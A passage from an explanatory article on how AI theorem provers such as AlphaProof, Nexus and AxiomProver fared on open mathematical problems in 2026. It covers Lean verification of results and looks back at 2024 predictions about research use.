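General-purpose models also went further on the 492 OEIS conjectures. The best one settled 147 of them (Adamczewski, 2026, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*). This is not directly comparable with Nexus's 44, because Adamczewski counted any Lean proof or disproof, while Google DeepMind counted only proofs of conjectures that people had confirmed were correctly translated and still open.

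AlphaProof is also used regularly to check formal statements for errors. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures run it on new submissions and on the existing collection, trying both to prove and to disprove each statement. An unexpected proof or disproof usually means that the Lean version is wrong. AlphaProof had already practised proving and disproving statements on millions of mistranslated problems.

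### Found in words, checked in Lean

In many research results of 2026, the prose argument came first and the Lean proof afterwards. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs of several Erdős problems and Aristotle translated them into Lean. Mathematicians generally regarded these problems as easy targets. One, problem 397, turned out to match a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test, which Lean could not detect because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new.

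*LeanMarathon* gives an example of how hard it can be to translate a finished proof into Lean. A Google DeepMind system based on Gemini Deep Think had solved Erdős problem 1051 in prose. The Lean version of the paper on that result runs to 8,513 lines, and Aristotle had failed to produce a Lean version after tens of hours.

The largest results used the same kind of check. OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. This establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem. Moalla and colleagues report that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. The accompanying Lean proof uses the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes. Lean proofs also confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question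 about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere. Both used statements already in the collection, so nobody could make the task easier by changing them.

Axios's *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five journals had accepted articles based on AxiomProver's proofs. AxiomProver itself translated the original questions into Lean, and people wrote the articles.

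### Mathematicians try it

Computer scientist Talia Ringer, who works on proof assistants, wrote a commentary for Nature when the AlphaProof article appeared in 2025. Two of Ringer's students had tried AlphaProof on lemmas from their work. It reportedly proved one in under a minute and disproved the other, which exposed a faulty definition. Number theorist Alex Kontorovich reportedly used it to refine statements.

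These anecdotes show that AlphaProof could be useful outside competitions, and that a disproof can help as much as a proof. They can't show how often AlphaProof helps, because users are more likely to mention one lemma it settled in a minute than ten on which it failed, and lemmas that suit Lean may not be typical of research. A record of every lemma a group submitted over several months, including the failures, would be much more informative.

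Tsoukalas and colleagues tried Nexus on four open questions in algebraic geometry and solved two, one of which had been open for about 15 years. Their collaborators also found some failed attempts useful, because Lean had already checked the finished parts and they could concentrate on the gaps. These results are encouraging, but they come from the system's developers and their collaborators.

One of those collaborators, Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University, has also tested Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which works in ordinary language. The university describes the two systems as complementary.

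### Two forecasts from 2024

On the day of the 2024 announcement, Andy Jiang asked in the forum discussion Wieser had opened whether AlphaProof could already help with research. "Research math: No," Kevin Buzzard replied. He called the Olympiad child's play compared with research, where an advance can take a person months or years. In his own area of number theory, Lean could not yet even express the interesting conjectures.

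Kim Morrison thought research uses were much closer, because a mathematician could ask the machine to prove a lemma and benefit even if it succeeded only occasionally. Luigi Massacci objected that an answer might take decades on an ordinary mathematician's computer.

Buzzard was right about AlphaProof as it was then. Two years later, its tree search solved none of the nine Erdős problems, even though its role there was easier than building new theory. But his answer proved wrong about AI provers in general in less than two years. His point about missing definitions has held up better, since Nexus still did best where Mathlib was strong. Even so, Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that AI can now help write the definitions too.

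Morrison described AlphaProof's eventual role almost exactly, except that the questions about lemmas usually come from Gemini. Massacci's objection has weakened, because AlphaProof's part in each Erdős problem cost about $60.

The forecast depended on being able to trust a positive answer. In a 2026 test called First Proof, mathematicians released ten lemmas from their unpublished papers and gave AI companies a week to prove them. OpenAI's model answered all ten in prose, and five of the proofs appeared to be correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Five correct proofs would be a great help to a researcher, but only after someone had identified which ones were correct.

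Joseph Myers made the most precise guess in the discussion. He did not expect AI to solve open problems at that point, but thought a list of 1,000 would probably contain a few with simple solutions that people had missed. Nexus solved nine out of 353, or about 25 per 1,000.
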